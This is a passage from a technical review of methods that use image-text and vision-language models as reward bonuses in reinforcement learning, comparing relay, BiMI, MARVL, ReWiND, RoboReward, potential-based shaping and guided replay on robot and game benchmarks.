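If the bonus seems to be misleading the agent, a designer can improve the similarity score, limit when the agent receives the bonus, or temporarily let another agent take over. Fu and colleagues retrain a small part of the score and regularly hand control to a second agent that never receives the bonus. Huang and colleagues give the bonus once per instruction, and only when the score exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues retrain the encoder, divide each task into stages and suppress low scores. Each group reports better results than with the raw score. But the raw score often did worse than no bonus, so a stricter test would compare each method with the task reward alone and with versions of itself that leave out the image-text model.

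### Correcting the score with the robot's own attempts

Fu and colleagues first checked how well the raw score separates good policies from bad ones. They scored 50 recordings from an expert, a random policy and a half-trained policy that never succeeded. The score curves of the expert and the half-trained policy overlapped heavily, and some frames from the half-trained policy scored as high as the expert's frames at the moment of success.

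To correct the score, they leave the image-text model LIV unchanged and add a small two-layer network after each of its encoders. The new score is the cosine between the outputs of these two networks. Training uses pairs of frames in which one frame should score higher than the other:

loss = max(0, score of worse frame − score of better frame + 0.1)

If a frame late in a successful attempt scores 0.24 and the frame ten steps before it scores 0.26, the loss is 0.26 − 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.12. Training adjusts the networks to reduce this loss, which reaches zero only when the later frame scores at least 0.1 more than the earlier one.

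Once the agent has succeeded at least once, some pairs consist of two frames taken ten steps apart in the same successful attempt, and the later frame should score higher. Other pairs match a frame from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt, and the frame from the successful attempt should score higher.

When successes are paired with failures, every frame of a successful attempt counts as good, including the first, and every frame of a failed attempt counts as bad, including any in which the gripper reached the handle. The opening frames of both look alike, so no score can satisfy all the pairs. The pairs still correct the most harmful errors, because the failed frames come from the agent's own attempts. If the arm keeps returning to a corner, frames of that corner accumulate in the set of failures and their score falls.

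The loss changes the size of the bonus as well as the order of the scores. In a successful attempt of 100 steps that met the margin throughout, the score would rise by 1.0, probably far more than the raw cosine does. With the bonus weight ρ fixed at 0.05, the agent would then receive a much larger bonus for progress. Fu and colleagues did not test the raw score rescaled to the same range, so part of the improvement may come from larger differences between scores rather than a better order.

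Before the first success, there are no good frames to learn from, so Fu and colleagues use a goal image, a picture of the finished task. They take two frames from failed attempts and measure how far each frame's LIV image vector is from that of the goal image. If one is closer by more than 0.2, it should score higher. This ordering doesn't use the sentence. A picture of an open door probably also shows the gripper in its position after pulling, so this step could even draw the arm more strongly to the corner where it got stuck.

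Such scores are often trained on comparisons between images. *Guiding reinforcement learning with shaping rewards provided by the vision–language model* (2025) also trains its shaping reward on pairs of images and reports faster learning than standard reinforcement learning on Meta-World.

### Taking turns with an agent that has no bonus

Fu and colleagues use a procedure called relay to help the agent reach its first success. At the start of each attempt, the program picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps at random. The agent with the bonus and a second SAC agent, trained on the task reward alone, then take turns of that length until the attempt ends. Both agents learn from the data that either one collects, each with its own reward. Once the shared data include 2,500 frames from successful attempts, the relay stops and the agent with the bonus acts alone. The final test evaluates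 only that agent.

In the attempt described earlier, the gripper stopped beside the window without touching the handle. With relay, the second agent may take over at that point. It earns nothing by staying there, and a few of its random movements may catch the handle. The success then enters the shared data, and the agent with the bonus can learn from a movement it would hardly ever have tried. Relay therefore remedies stalled learning, but it cannot fix a shifted optimum, where even an agent that has learned to succeed goes back to hovering.

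The main test used the same ten Meta-World tasks, five seeds and fixed goals as the raw-score runs, in which adding LIV lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. The table gives success rates in percent, and all versions in it include relay. It omits closing the drawer, which every version learned, and two tasks that none learned, inserting the peg and picking and placing the puck.

| Task | Relay with raw LIV score | Score corrected after first success | Score also corrected with goal image |
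|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open door | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open drawer | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Push puck | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close window | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open window | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over all ten | 54 | 70 | 76 |

Relay alone nearly doubled the number of successful runs, from 14 out of 50 with the raw score to 27. Correcting the score after the first success added eight more successes. The goal image added only three, one on the button and two on the puck, so its benefit is uncertain.

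The correction in the middle column starts only after an agent's first success, so it cannot help the agent find that success. It probably helps the agent repeat a success it found by chance. On the puck task, two of five runs with the correction ended with a working policy, compared with none with relay alone.

The advantage was smaller when the goal moved between attempts. The average success rate was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with relay and 64.6% with the full method. Given the spread between runs, the gain from relay is about 1.6 standard errors and could be luck, while the gain from the full method is about 3.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. On the puck task, the full method's success rate fell from 80% to 6%. Its policy had learned to shove the object to the goal without grasping it, which is less reliable when the goal is far away. Fu and colleagues also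 used a single goal image for all attempts, so it usually showed the goal in the wrong place.

### What the image-text model adds to relay

These results show that the full method beats the sparse task reward alone, but not how much of the gain comes from image-text similarity.

The method clearly needs relay, because without it the agent failed completely on the button and the door, even with the correction and the goal image. But Fu and colleagues tested relay only with the bonus present. Switching between two policies in one attempt produces more varied behaviour than either policy alone, and this may account for some of the rise from 37% to 54%. Two agents trained on the task reward alone could also take turns and share their data, but the appendices contain no such run. They also contain no relay run with the randomly projected score, which had done almost as well as the real LIV score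 in the earlier comparison.

Fu and colleagues also trained their method without LIV's pretrained representations. This version did worse than the full method but better than the task reward alone. The pretrained model therefore helps, but it is not the only source of the gain. The small networks can learn a useful score from successes, failures and a goal image, without pretrained knowledge of objects such as doors.

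Fu and colleagues also varied the sentence for the button and drawer tasks. A detailed instruction ("Grab the white handle and open the green drawer") sped up learning, while the text "None" usually led to poor results. They conclude that better instructions give better rewards. This effect is hard to explain given the method's design, because each agent is trained with a single sentence. The network after the text encoder always receives the same input, and training can move its output anywhere. The two added networks also scramble the relation between text and image at the start of training. The sentence may still affect how quickly the networks learn, but two tasks are too few to rule out chance.

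Replacing LIV with CLIP gave 70%, compared with 38% for CLIP without relay or correction, so the gain is not specific to LIV. But this comparison adds all the components at once, so it cannot separate their effects either.

The sparse baseline also lacks the goal image, but both agents receive the task reward, which identifies successes. The 70% result without a goal image is therefore the fairest one to compare with 37%.

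### Paying once, above a threshold

Huang and colleagues' method, BiMI (binary mutual information), limits how much reward the agent can get from the score, but does not correct the score during training. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its score for the current instruction reaches a threshold q̂, and then moves on to the next instruction. It therefore has no incentive to stay in the same scene to collect more reward.

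The threshold is set using clips that match their instructions, and it should be low enough for about 90% of them to pass. The published procedure uses the 90th percentile of their scores, which would reject 90% of them. The models' reported recognition rates of 95 to 98% fit a threshold near the 10th percentile, so the error is probably in the write-up. Calibrating on matching clips limits false negative rewards but not false positive ones, because the number of wrong scenes that also pass depends on the encoder. In MiniGrid tests, nearly 30% of the pairs that the fine-tuned CLIP models accepted were wrong, even before any agent could learn to exploit the errors.

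The second part of BiMI reduces the reward for instructions that pass the threshold too often:

bonus = max(1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0)

The term 1[score ≥ q̂] equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. To find p(l), the program counts how often each instruction l passed the threshold in the previous round of training and divides by the total for all instructions. If "climb the ladder" accounted for 60% of the total, its bonus falls to 0.4, while an instruction that accounted for 1% earns 0.99.

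This correction needs several instructions, because with a single goal sentence p(l) is always 1 and the bonus is always 0. A designer with one sentence could use the threshold and the one-time reward, but not the full formula.

The table uses the same scale as the earlier results for these games. Pixl2R and ELLM- are the two similarity rewards from before, and DEIR is the novelty bonus.

| Reward added to the task reward | MiniGrid | Crafter | Montezuma's Revenge |
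|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.151 |
| DEIR | 55.5 | 19.7 | 0.174 |
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 31.2 | 10.7 | 0.137 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 37.5 | 8.0 | 0.162 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI + DEIR | 57.7 | 11.0 | 0.267 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 29.7 | 11.1 | 0.151 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 33.6 | 9.4 | 0.156 |
| ELLM-, BiMI + DEIR | 56.2 | 13.1 | 0.279 |

Huang and colleagues measure improvement against the unfiltered bonus, which makes the gains look large. In MiniGrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5, but the improvement over plain PPO was only about 50%. The filter undid the damage caused by the raw bonus but added little when the agent already explored well. With DEIR alone, the agent scored 55.5. Adding the filtered bonus raised this to 57.7, a difference within the spread between runs.

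Montezuma's Revenge gives the best evidence that a filtered bonus can add something to a novelty bonus. The score rose from 0.174 with DEIR to 0.267 with DEIR and filtered Pixl2R, with a spread of only 0.016. If the formula uses percentages, this corresponds to always completing about five of the 97 instructions instead of a little over three. The agent also learned to grab the first key more often, and received far less reward for falling off cliffs. Neither filtered bonus achieved much without a novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rare instruction rewards serve as anchor points, while the novelty bonus keeps the agent exploring between them. (The training settings for this game name random network distillation as the novelty bonus, so the combination may not have used DEIR.)

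In Crafter, every filtered version scored below plain PPO, and the threshold alone left the agent well below it. Subtracting p(l) made the results worse because the player has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the formula treats frequent success as a sign of error. The fixed list of instructions also omits what to do when zombies attack, which filtering cannot correct.

Besides the threshold, the BiMI runs differ from the earlier ones in when the agent moves to the next instruction. Earlier agents could advance after a few steps of doing nothing useful, while BiMI agents advance when the score passes the threshold. Some of the improvement in MiniGrid may come from this change alone. But a false positive now moves the agent past an instruction it has not carried out, and the agent can no longer earn the reward for carrying it out in that attempt. A run with the old bonus and the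 new rule would separate the two effects.

### Stages and a direction from start to goal

Zhou and colleagues make the most changes to the score. Their method, MARVL, addresses the problem that CLIP's image vectors group by camera angle rather than by task. They collected 500 images of Meta-World scenes produced by random movements, with each scene shown from several angles, and trained two copies of CLIP's image encoder on them. One copy is meant to encode the scene and the other the camera angle. A third network takes the scene vector from one image and the camera vector from another, and is trained to generate an image of the first scene from the second angle. It can only do this well if the two vectors contain separate information. Additional training terms keep the scene vector stable across angles and close to the vector of the matching sentence. After training, Zhou and colleagues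 discard the camera encoder and use the scene encoder to compute the bonus.

They also split each task into stages, each with its own sentence and target image. The agent moves to the next stage when the current frame is similar enough to the target image.

Within a stage, they reduce changes in the image vector that have nothing to do with progress. Let v_start be the vector of the stage's first frame and v_target that of its target image. The direction from start to target is d = v_target − v_start. Any frame's vector can then be written as:

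v = v_start + c·d + e

Here c measures how far the frame has moved along the direction d. It is 0 at the start and 1 at the target image. The remainder e is at right angles to d and includes irrelevant changes. The method multiplies e by 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1, and leaves c unchanged. At α = 0.9, e shrinks to a tenth of its size. The method treats the sentence similarly, using the difference between, say, "robot press button" and "robot arm".

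This makes the target image more important than the sentence. As α approaches 1, the bonus depends on the current frame only through c, which comes entirely from images. The sentence still affects how the bonus changes with c, but no longer determines which visual changes count as progress.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the projection improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that c rises with progress on average. If the target image shows an open door and a gripper in a new position, a gripper that reaches that position while the door is shut also moves some way along d. The published checks use expert recordings, which would rarely show the gripper there with the door shut. Dividing the task into stages should help, because the agent has to match an image of the gripper on the handle before it starts earning rewards for the pull.

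The last step is a gate that suppresses low scores:

bonus = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(score − θ)))

The threshold θ is a chosen percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 training steps, and κ sets how sharply the bonus rises around it. *Reward-Zero* used a similar curve with a fixed threshold of 0.7, which its scores may never have reached. Setting θ from measured scores avoids that problem.

Unlike BiMI, the gate lets the agent collect the bonus at every step, so the agent can receive nearly 1 per step from any wrong scene that passes, instead of a typical cosine of 0.3. In the earlier hovering example, hovering would then become the best policy at a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.033. The experiments probably avoided this problem because they reuse Fu and colleagues' code, which gives a reward of −1 for every step without success.

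### How MARVL compares, and what its agents know

Zhou and colleagues compared MARVL with the task reward alone, the raw LIV score, relay, and Fu and colleagues' full method on eight Meta-World tasks, with five seeds each. They reported the results as learning curves, in which MARVL generally learned faster and reached higher success rates than the other methods. It matched Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on pressing the button and closing the window, and beat it on pushing the puck and opening the door. MARVL did not use relay, so its agents reached their first successes without a second agent to get them unstuck.

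Removing parts of the method had different effects:

- Without the retrained encoder, performance fell consistently.
- Without either the stages or the projection, agents reached the same final success rate but took longer.
- Without the gate, learning on the door was slower, and performance on the button collapsed during training.

MARVL also kept a high success rate on Panda-Gym, a benchmark with a different robot and visual style, without further training of the encoder. The version with unmodified CLIP did much worse there. On two Meta-World tasks, agents learned to succeed with each of three camera positions. These results suggest that the encoder learned something about scenes beyond the 500 training images.

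The stage images give MARVL information that the sparse baseline lacks. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues chose simulator frames showing each stage completed. Each frame identifies an intermediate state for the agent to aim for, and knowing those states is a large part of solving an exploration problem.

They argue that stages add structure rather than supervision, and in the appendix they replace the simulator frames with generated ones. A language model rewrites the instruction as a series of steps, and an image model draws the result of each. On the button task, agents trained with generated images learned faster and performed better in the end than agents trained with simulator frames, although their results varied more from run to run. On other tasks, they remained competitive. Using generated images answers much of the objection about human help, since a designer no longer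 needs a picture of the solved task. But the advantage over the baseline may still come from the generated plan and pictures rather than the similarity between image and sentence.

Three runs that appear in neither the main experiments nor the appendices would help settle this. One would score frames against the stage images without any sentence. Another would give the same stages to the relay agent. The simplest would give a fixed reward for reaching each stage, with no score in between.

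### Scorers trained to judge progress

These methods are all meant to make a general-purpose similarity score safe to use. A designer could instead train a model from the start to judge a robot's progress. If that model rarely rewards the wrong behaviour, filters and relays may be unnecessary.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that takes video of the attempt so far and the instruction, and predicts the fraction of the task completed. (This is not the group behind *Reward-Zero*.) The training target is 0.5 halfway through a successful recording, and 0 throughout if the instruction belongs to a different recording. To imitate failures, the group plays a recording forwards to a random point and then backwards for some frames, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it. The target falls during the reversed frames. The training data combined five demonstrations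 of each of 20 Meta-World tasks with about 356,000 recordings of real robots.

Several scorers were tested on 17 new Meta-World tasks, using failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by agents in training. A scorer's rank correlation is 1 if it put the three groups in the right order on every task, and −1 if it reversed them on every task.

| Scorer | Order of frames in successful recordings | Order of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
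|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without reversed film | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Video-Language Critic tracked successful recordings fairly well but tended to rank failures too high. In this comparison it was trained only on successes, whereas its original training also included failed attempts. Training on reversed videos improved ReWiND's ranking of failed and successful attempts more than its ordering of frames in successful recordings. Both results support the earlier point that a score can look good on expert recordings and still reward the wrong behaviour.

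ReWiND still makes mistakes. Its average of 0.82 is what a scorer would get if it ordered the three groups correctly on 11 tasks and swapped two neighbouring groups on the other six. A scorer that ranks a near miss above a success on even a few tasks can mislead an agent on those tasks.

On eight new tasks, agents trained with ReWiND's score reached a 79% success rate after 100,000 steps. Agents trained with Video-Language Critic reached about 40%, and those with only the success reward stayed near zero. All of them had first learned from the demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably, so the result is more about adapting a policy than exploring from scratch. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The training did not help when the starting policy confidently performed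 the wrong task.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to watch a whole attempt and grade the result from 1 to 5. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers created more by pairing successful recordings with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and by cutting recordings short. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. The larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested, but its error reached 1.39 on one two-armed robot. Average error does not distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low, so it does not give a false positive rate.

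Lee and colleagues then trained a pretrained policy further on a real robot arm, with the larger model's grade as the only reward. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5 | 10 |
| Human judgement of success | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The trained grader came much closer to human judgement than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general 2025 robotics model. But human judgement, in effect a sparse task reward, still did better on both tasks. No run combined the grade with human judgement, so the experiment cannot show whether the grade would help as a bonus.

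In a separate simulation test, agents learned almost as fast from a model's progress grades as from the exact success signal, but significantly more slowly from a model that judged only success or failure. This may be because a mistaken verdict reverses the whole reward, while a mistaken grade is often off by only one level. A filter that uses a threshold to turn a good progress score into a yes or no may therefore discard useful information, at least when the task has only one instruction.

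Better scorers reduce the need to filter out wrong scenes, but training runs still need to limit how often the agent collects the bonus. Suppose a drawer is almost open and the model correctly scores it at 0.9. If the agent receives that score at every step, it can earn a discounted total of 90 by holding the drawer there forever, at a discount factor of 0.99. ReWiND uses per-step scores like this and ends the attempt on success, so without a time limit, the success reward would have to be about 90 for finishing to earn as much as holding the drawer still. RoboReward avoids this problem by grading each attempt only once.

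A fixed threshold is also hard to add to such a scorer. Zhang and colleagues considered using one to detect success automatically, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks, so they relied on a person to signal success. More scorers have appeared since. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites one of them, Robometer, which learns from comparisons between trajectories. The missing experiment is to train agents from scratch on a sparse task reward with one of these scorers, with and without a filter or relay.

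## Training runs with designs that leave the best policy unchanged

Even a well-trained scorer makes mistakes, and a mistake in a per-step bonus can turn the wrong behaviour into the best policy. Potential-based shaping removes that risk because the agent receives only the discounted change in a score, and these changes cancel over a whole attempt. Müller and Kudenko based their 2026 method, VLM-PBRS, on this guarantee. They argue that wrong judgements about the images can slow learning but cannot make the final policy worse. That is true if training continues indefinitely, but in practice it depends on how long the agent takes to recover from a misleading potential.

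### From image comparisons to a potential

VLM-PBRS does not use cosine similarity. Its judgements are preference labels from a vision-language model, a generative model that takes images and text and writes an answer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about CLIP scores. The method works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a bonus, while the program stores the camera images.
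2. The program draws random pairs of stored images and sends each pair to the model with a goal sentence such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
3. A small network learns to give each image a score r that fits these answers.
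4. The program converts the scores into potentials, recalculates the shaping reward of every stored step, and continues training the agent with SAC.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat every 4,000 steps with 20 new pairs, so a run of a million steps needs only about 5,000 comparisons. The agents learned more slowly with 5 pairs per round, but 10, 20 and 40 pairs gave similar results.

The network in step 3 treats the difference between two scores as the strength of a preference:

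P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If image A scores 1 and image B scores −1, the predicted probability that the model prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

The scores have no natural limits, so Müller and Kudenko pass them through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

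Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))), and Φ(s) = 0 where an attempt ends

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the task reward of 1, so reaching the goal still brings a positive total. The zero removes the leftover term at the end of an attempt, which in these experiments comes only at the time limit.

With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from a scene with a score of −1 to one with a score of 1 raises the potential from 0.24 to 0.66 and gives the agent a bonus of 0.41. Moving back gives a penalty of 0.42, and staying in the higher-scoring scene gives a penalty of 0.007 per step.

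The program recalculates the stored rewards after each update, so every training batch uses a single version of the potential and the terms still cancel. But the agent's value estimates come partly from older versions, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that changing the potential so often may hinder learning.

### Results on seven tasks

Müller and Kudenko tested on four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm must operate one object among many. They used two fairly small models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for the kitchen. The agents received exact positions, so only the labelling depended on the images. They ran each method five times per task. The learning curves show the discounted task return, which is higher when the agent finishes early and keeps the object in place, so there are no success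 rates to compare with those of other studies.

The table shows the accuracy of the labels next to the outcome. The last column is for RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that learns a score from preferences in the same way but gives it to the agent directly at every step. Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to RL-VLM-F for this comparison.

| Task | Correct labels (%) | Change in potential, compared with task reward only | Score added directly |
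|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4 | Much faster, also ahead of the dense reward | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 54.7 | Much faster | Similar gain |
| Open drawer | 47.7 | Slightly better | Below task reward only |
| Open door | 48.5 | Slightly better | Below task reward only |
| Open microwave | 75.3 | Better | Similar gain |
| Turn on burner | 70.2 | Better | Interfered with learning |
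| Flip light switch | 60.4 | Better | Interfered with learning |

On the button and window tasks, all runs with VLM-PBRS approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. With the task reward alone, some runs found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, but many never found it and stayed at zero, which is the problem a bonus is supposed to solve. In the kitchen, learning with VLM-PBRS was slower and less reliable, but still better than with the task reward alone.

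A difference in replay buffer size weakens the comparison. The agents with a learned score trained on their latest 200,000 steps, while the agents with only the task reward kept up to a million. A rare success makes up a larger share of a smaller buffer, but it also disappears sooner. A run with only the task reward and the smaller buffer would show how much this matters.

### The same score as a per-step bonus

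This is the closest available test of potential form against direct addition, because both methods learn their scores from the same kind of labels. Potential form did at least as well on all seven tasks and clearly better on five. Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures of direct addition to labelling errors that lead the agent to a worse policy.

A shifted optimum is possible in this setup, even though the agent earns 1 at every step after success. The published settings list a sigmoid for both methods, which would put the direct bonus between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose a wrong scene scores 0.9, while the route to the open door and the open door itself both score 0.2. If the door takes 50 steps to open, the discounted returns are:

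staying in the wrong scene: 0.9 × 100 = 90

opening the door: 0.2 × 100 + 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 80.5

With a bonus weight of 0.05, the same returns would be 4.5 and 61.5, so opening the door would earn far more. Müller and Kudenko do not mention any weight on the direct bonus, so they may have compared the potential with a bonus that was too large. A smaller weight might not prevent stalled learning, but it would help separate the two explanations.

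### Label accuracy and learning speed

To measure accuracy, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert attempts and had the model compare every image with every other in both orders. The labels for the drawer and the door were slightly less accurate than always choosing the same position, which would be right 49.5% of the time.

Ovis2 preferred the second image in 81% of comparisons for the button and in 89 to 94% for the other three Meta-World tasks. This preference largely cancels out when similar pairs appear in both orders. The published counts imply that when Ovis2 chose the first image, it was right about 90% of the time for the window and 75% for the button, but only about a third of the time for the drawer and 45% for the door. These accuracies fit the training results better than the overall accuracies do, because learning was much faster for the window and button than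 for the other two tasks.

Label accuracy predicts the size of the gain poorly across the seven tasks. The kitchen labels were the most accurate, but performance improved more on the Meta-World button and window tasks. The kitchen tasks are also harder to explore, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. In addition, the accuracies were measured on expert images, whereas the labels in training compare whatever scenes the agent has reached.

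To vary only the accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that computes labels from the true positions and flips a set share of them at random. They trained 20 agents on the door task at each accuracy level. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and from about 60% accuracy they did better than with the task reward alone. Below 50%, where the potential mostly points away from the goal, agents tended to do worse than the sparse baseline early in training.

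The versions that started poorly recovered later. Müller and Kudenko report that every version outperformed the sparse baseline, even the one with every label wrong, which is compatible with the poor start only if they mean later in training. A potential that is wrong everywhere can't guide the agent to the door, so the gain must have another cause. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make exploration more varied. Under a positive potential, standing still earns a slightly negative shaping reward, which makes untried actions look better. The smaller store of past steps could also explain the gain. In either case, part of the benefit in the main results may have nothing to do with the goal sentence.

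### How a misleading potential can stall learning

Suppose the potential is 0.3 beside the door handle and 0.8 in the corner where the gripper would be after opening the door. If the gripper can reach the corner in one step, the move earns 0.49. Each step of waiting there then brings a penalty of 0.008, which adds up to 0.8 after discounting if the attempt never ends. The corner is therefore no better than any other way of failing. But the agent heads there at first because it receives the 0.49 immediately, while its estimates take much longer to reflect hundreds of small penalties.

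Once the estimates are accurate, the attraction disappears, because every policy that never succeeds has the same return, as it does under the task reward alone. A good potential's pull towards the handle fades in the same way. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) that a fixed potential acts like starting estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Shaping therefore has limited time to lead the agent to its first success, and a misleading potential can waste that time.

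Müller and Kudenko (2025) report an extreme case in Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step until the pole falls. The agent learns this well without shaping, but its performance stayed close to zero when they lowered the potential of all non-final states by a constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shift that adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step also adds about 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. Keeping the pole up is still the best policy, because the extra 1 per step is worth just as much over time as the 100, and the task reward comes on top. But the agent gets the 100 at once by letting the pole fall, and it had not learned to stop doing so by the end of training.

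That failure came from a badly chosen constant, whereas older experiments tested potentials that contained false information about the task. Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, used a maze where an agent collects flags and carries them to an exit. The potential rose with each completed step of a plan. When the plan relied on a passage that didn't exist, the effect on SARSA, a simple learner, was "destructive". DynaQ, which also builds a model of the maze and practises in it, came close to the best solution and did better with the flawed plan than without shaping.

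In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) gave SARSA agents plans that listed one to three flags missing from the maze. The best policy was unchanged because the final potentials were set to zero. The agents still stayed below the best return for all 50,000 attempts, with no significant change after the first 5,000. Agents that could check for the missing flags and delete them from the plan caught up with correctly informed agents after a few hundred attempts.

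This is strong evidence that learning can stall under a potential. It does not show that the flawed plan was worse than no plan, because the experiment did not include an agent without shaping. In the 2008 maze, SARSA without shaping never learned to collect more than one flag. Efthymiadis and colleagues report that a flawed plan was sometimes worse than none in the earlier results, while Grześ and Kudenko conclude from those results that shaping generally did best even with errors in the plan.

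If training is unlimited, inaccurate labels therefore only slow learning, but they can make the agent fail when the number of training steps is fixed. For example, an agent that needs ten million steps to recover will fail if training stops after one million.

### Potentials from CLIP and from progress models

No study seems to compare an agent trained with a raw CLIP cosine added at every step with one trained with the discounted change in the same cosine, though this is the most relevant comparison for image-text similarity. Zhang and colleagues call the CLIP score in *Reward-Zero* a potential, but their bonus includes a second term that is not covered by the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a form the guarantee covers, adding the discounted change in a progress score to a reward of 1 for completing the task, but its score comes from a model trained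 to judge robot progress.

The door task from Fu and colleagues would be a good place to run the comparison. Every agent failed on it once the raw LIV score was added. If the score were added in potential form instead, the agent could no longer keep collecting a bonus in the corner, although it would still receive one for getting there.

The potential in VLM-PBRS can rise by almost 0.9 over an attempt, while a raw cosine similarity changes far less. Multiplying the cosine would amplify its fluctuations between frames along with the signal of progress, so a fair test would use several scales for both.

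*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses potential differences from pretrained models, but to train text-based agents. Its method raised success rates in two simulated environments by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on outcomes alone. The method applies a steeper discount to future rewards than the one used in the potential differences, so the terms do not fully cancel and the guarantee of an unchanged best policy does not apply.

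### Choosing which experience to replay

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and use the model's output elsewhere in training. Algorithms such as SAC store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from batches drawn from it, usually at random. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to influence which steps go into the batches.

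The program cuts the agent's experience into clips of 32 frames. In the background, a model with 1 billion parameters labels each clip once, "yes" if it clearly shows the goal being satisfied and "no" otherwise. At the start of training, all steps in a batch are drawn at random. The share drawn from "yes" clips then rises steadily to one half by 500,000 steps. A clip wrongly labeled "yes" takes up space in the batches but earns the agent no reward.

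The tests used DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and Scene, a set of robot-arm tasks with a cube, a drawer, a window and lock buttons. Sharony and colleagues compared their method with random replay and with prioritized replay, which favours steps where the agent's value estimate was most wrong. On Scene, their method also used the size of that error to choose among the "yes" clips. The table gives the highest average success rate over five seeds during training, in percent, on the hardest task of each kind. DQN, IQN and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, like SAC.

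| Task and algorithm | Random replay | Prioritized replay | Model-guided replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 16×16, DQN | 24 | 80 | 100 |
| DoorKey 16×16, IQN | 24 | 16 | 64 |
| Scene 5, SAC | 44 | 62 | 88 |
| Scene 5, TD3 | 28 | 44 | 70 |

On the easiest tasks, all methods reached 100%, but the guided agents usually got there in fewer steps. The model slowed each training step by about 12%, but in most cases faster learning still shortened total training time.

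Sharony and colleagues also ran a control that most work on similarity bonuses lacks. They changed the images given to the model but kept the task and the agent's own observations the same. Swapping the images of objects, for instance drawing keys as lava, made learning slower and less consistent. Replacing the objects with abstract patterns reduced performance to about the level of prioritized replay. A real part of the gain therefore comes from recognising the objects.

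The gradual start also matters. On the large DoorKey grid, agents that trained only on "yes" clips from the beginning never succeeded, compared with a 24% success rate for random replay. A filter can therefore stop an agent from learning even if it leaves the reward unchanged. Guided replay may also distort value estimates when the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails, because favouring clips that show success makes the action look more reliable than it is. Drawing half of each batch at random limits this effect.

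Replay also does little for an agent that has never succeeded. In DoorKey, every stored reward is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, no matter which clips it trains on. The method mainly helps the agent learn more from its first few successes. The Scene tasks did not test unaided exploration either, because every agent started with ten demonstrations and received a shaping reward based on the true number of completed subgoals.

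## Pretraining and novelty-seeking guided by image-text models

Guided replay does little until the agent has succeeded at least once, so the first success has to come from another method. An image-text model can help produce it without being part of the task reward. A designer can train the agent on similarity scores before the task begins and then drop them, or use the model's image vectors only to judge which scenes are new. Either approach is useful only if the model's semantic knowledge improves on ordinary novelty-seeking, which already makes an agent explore without recognizing objects such as doors.

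If the bonus is used only during pretraining, it cannot change which policy is optimal for the task, because the agent later trains on the task reward alone. Learning can still stall if pretraining has taught the arm to hover beside the handle. Pretraining therefore helps only if the pretrained agent sometimes completes the task.

### How LAMP pretrains on many sentences

Adeniji and colleagues call their method LAMP, short for language reward modulated pretraining. A simulated arm in RLBench practises for 100,000 steps with changing objects and instructions:

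1. At the start of each episode, the program puts random household objects on the table. It usually also covers the table, walls and floor with textures cut from first-person videos.
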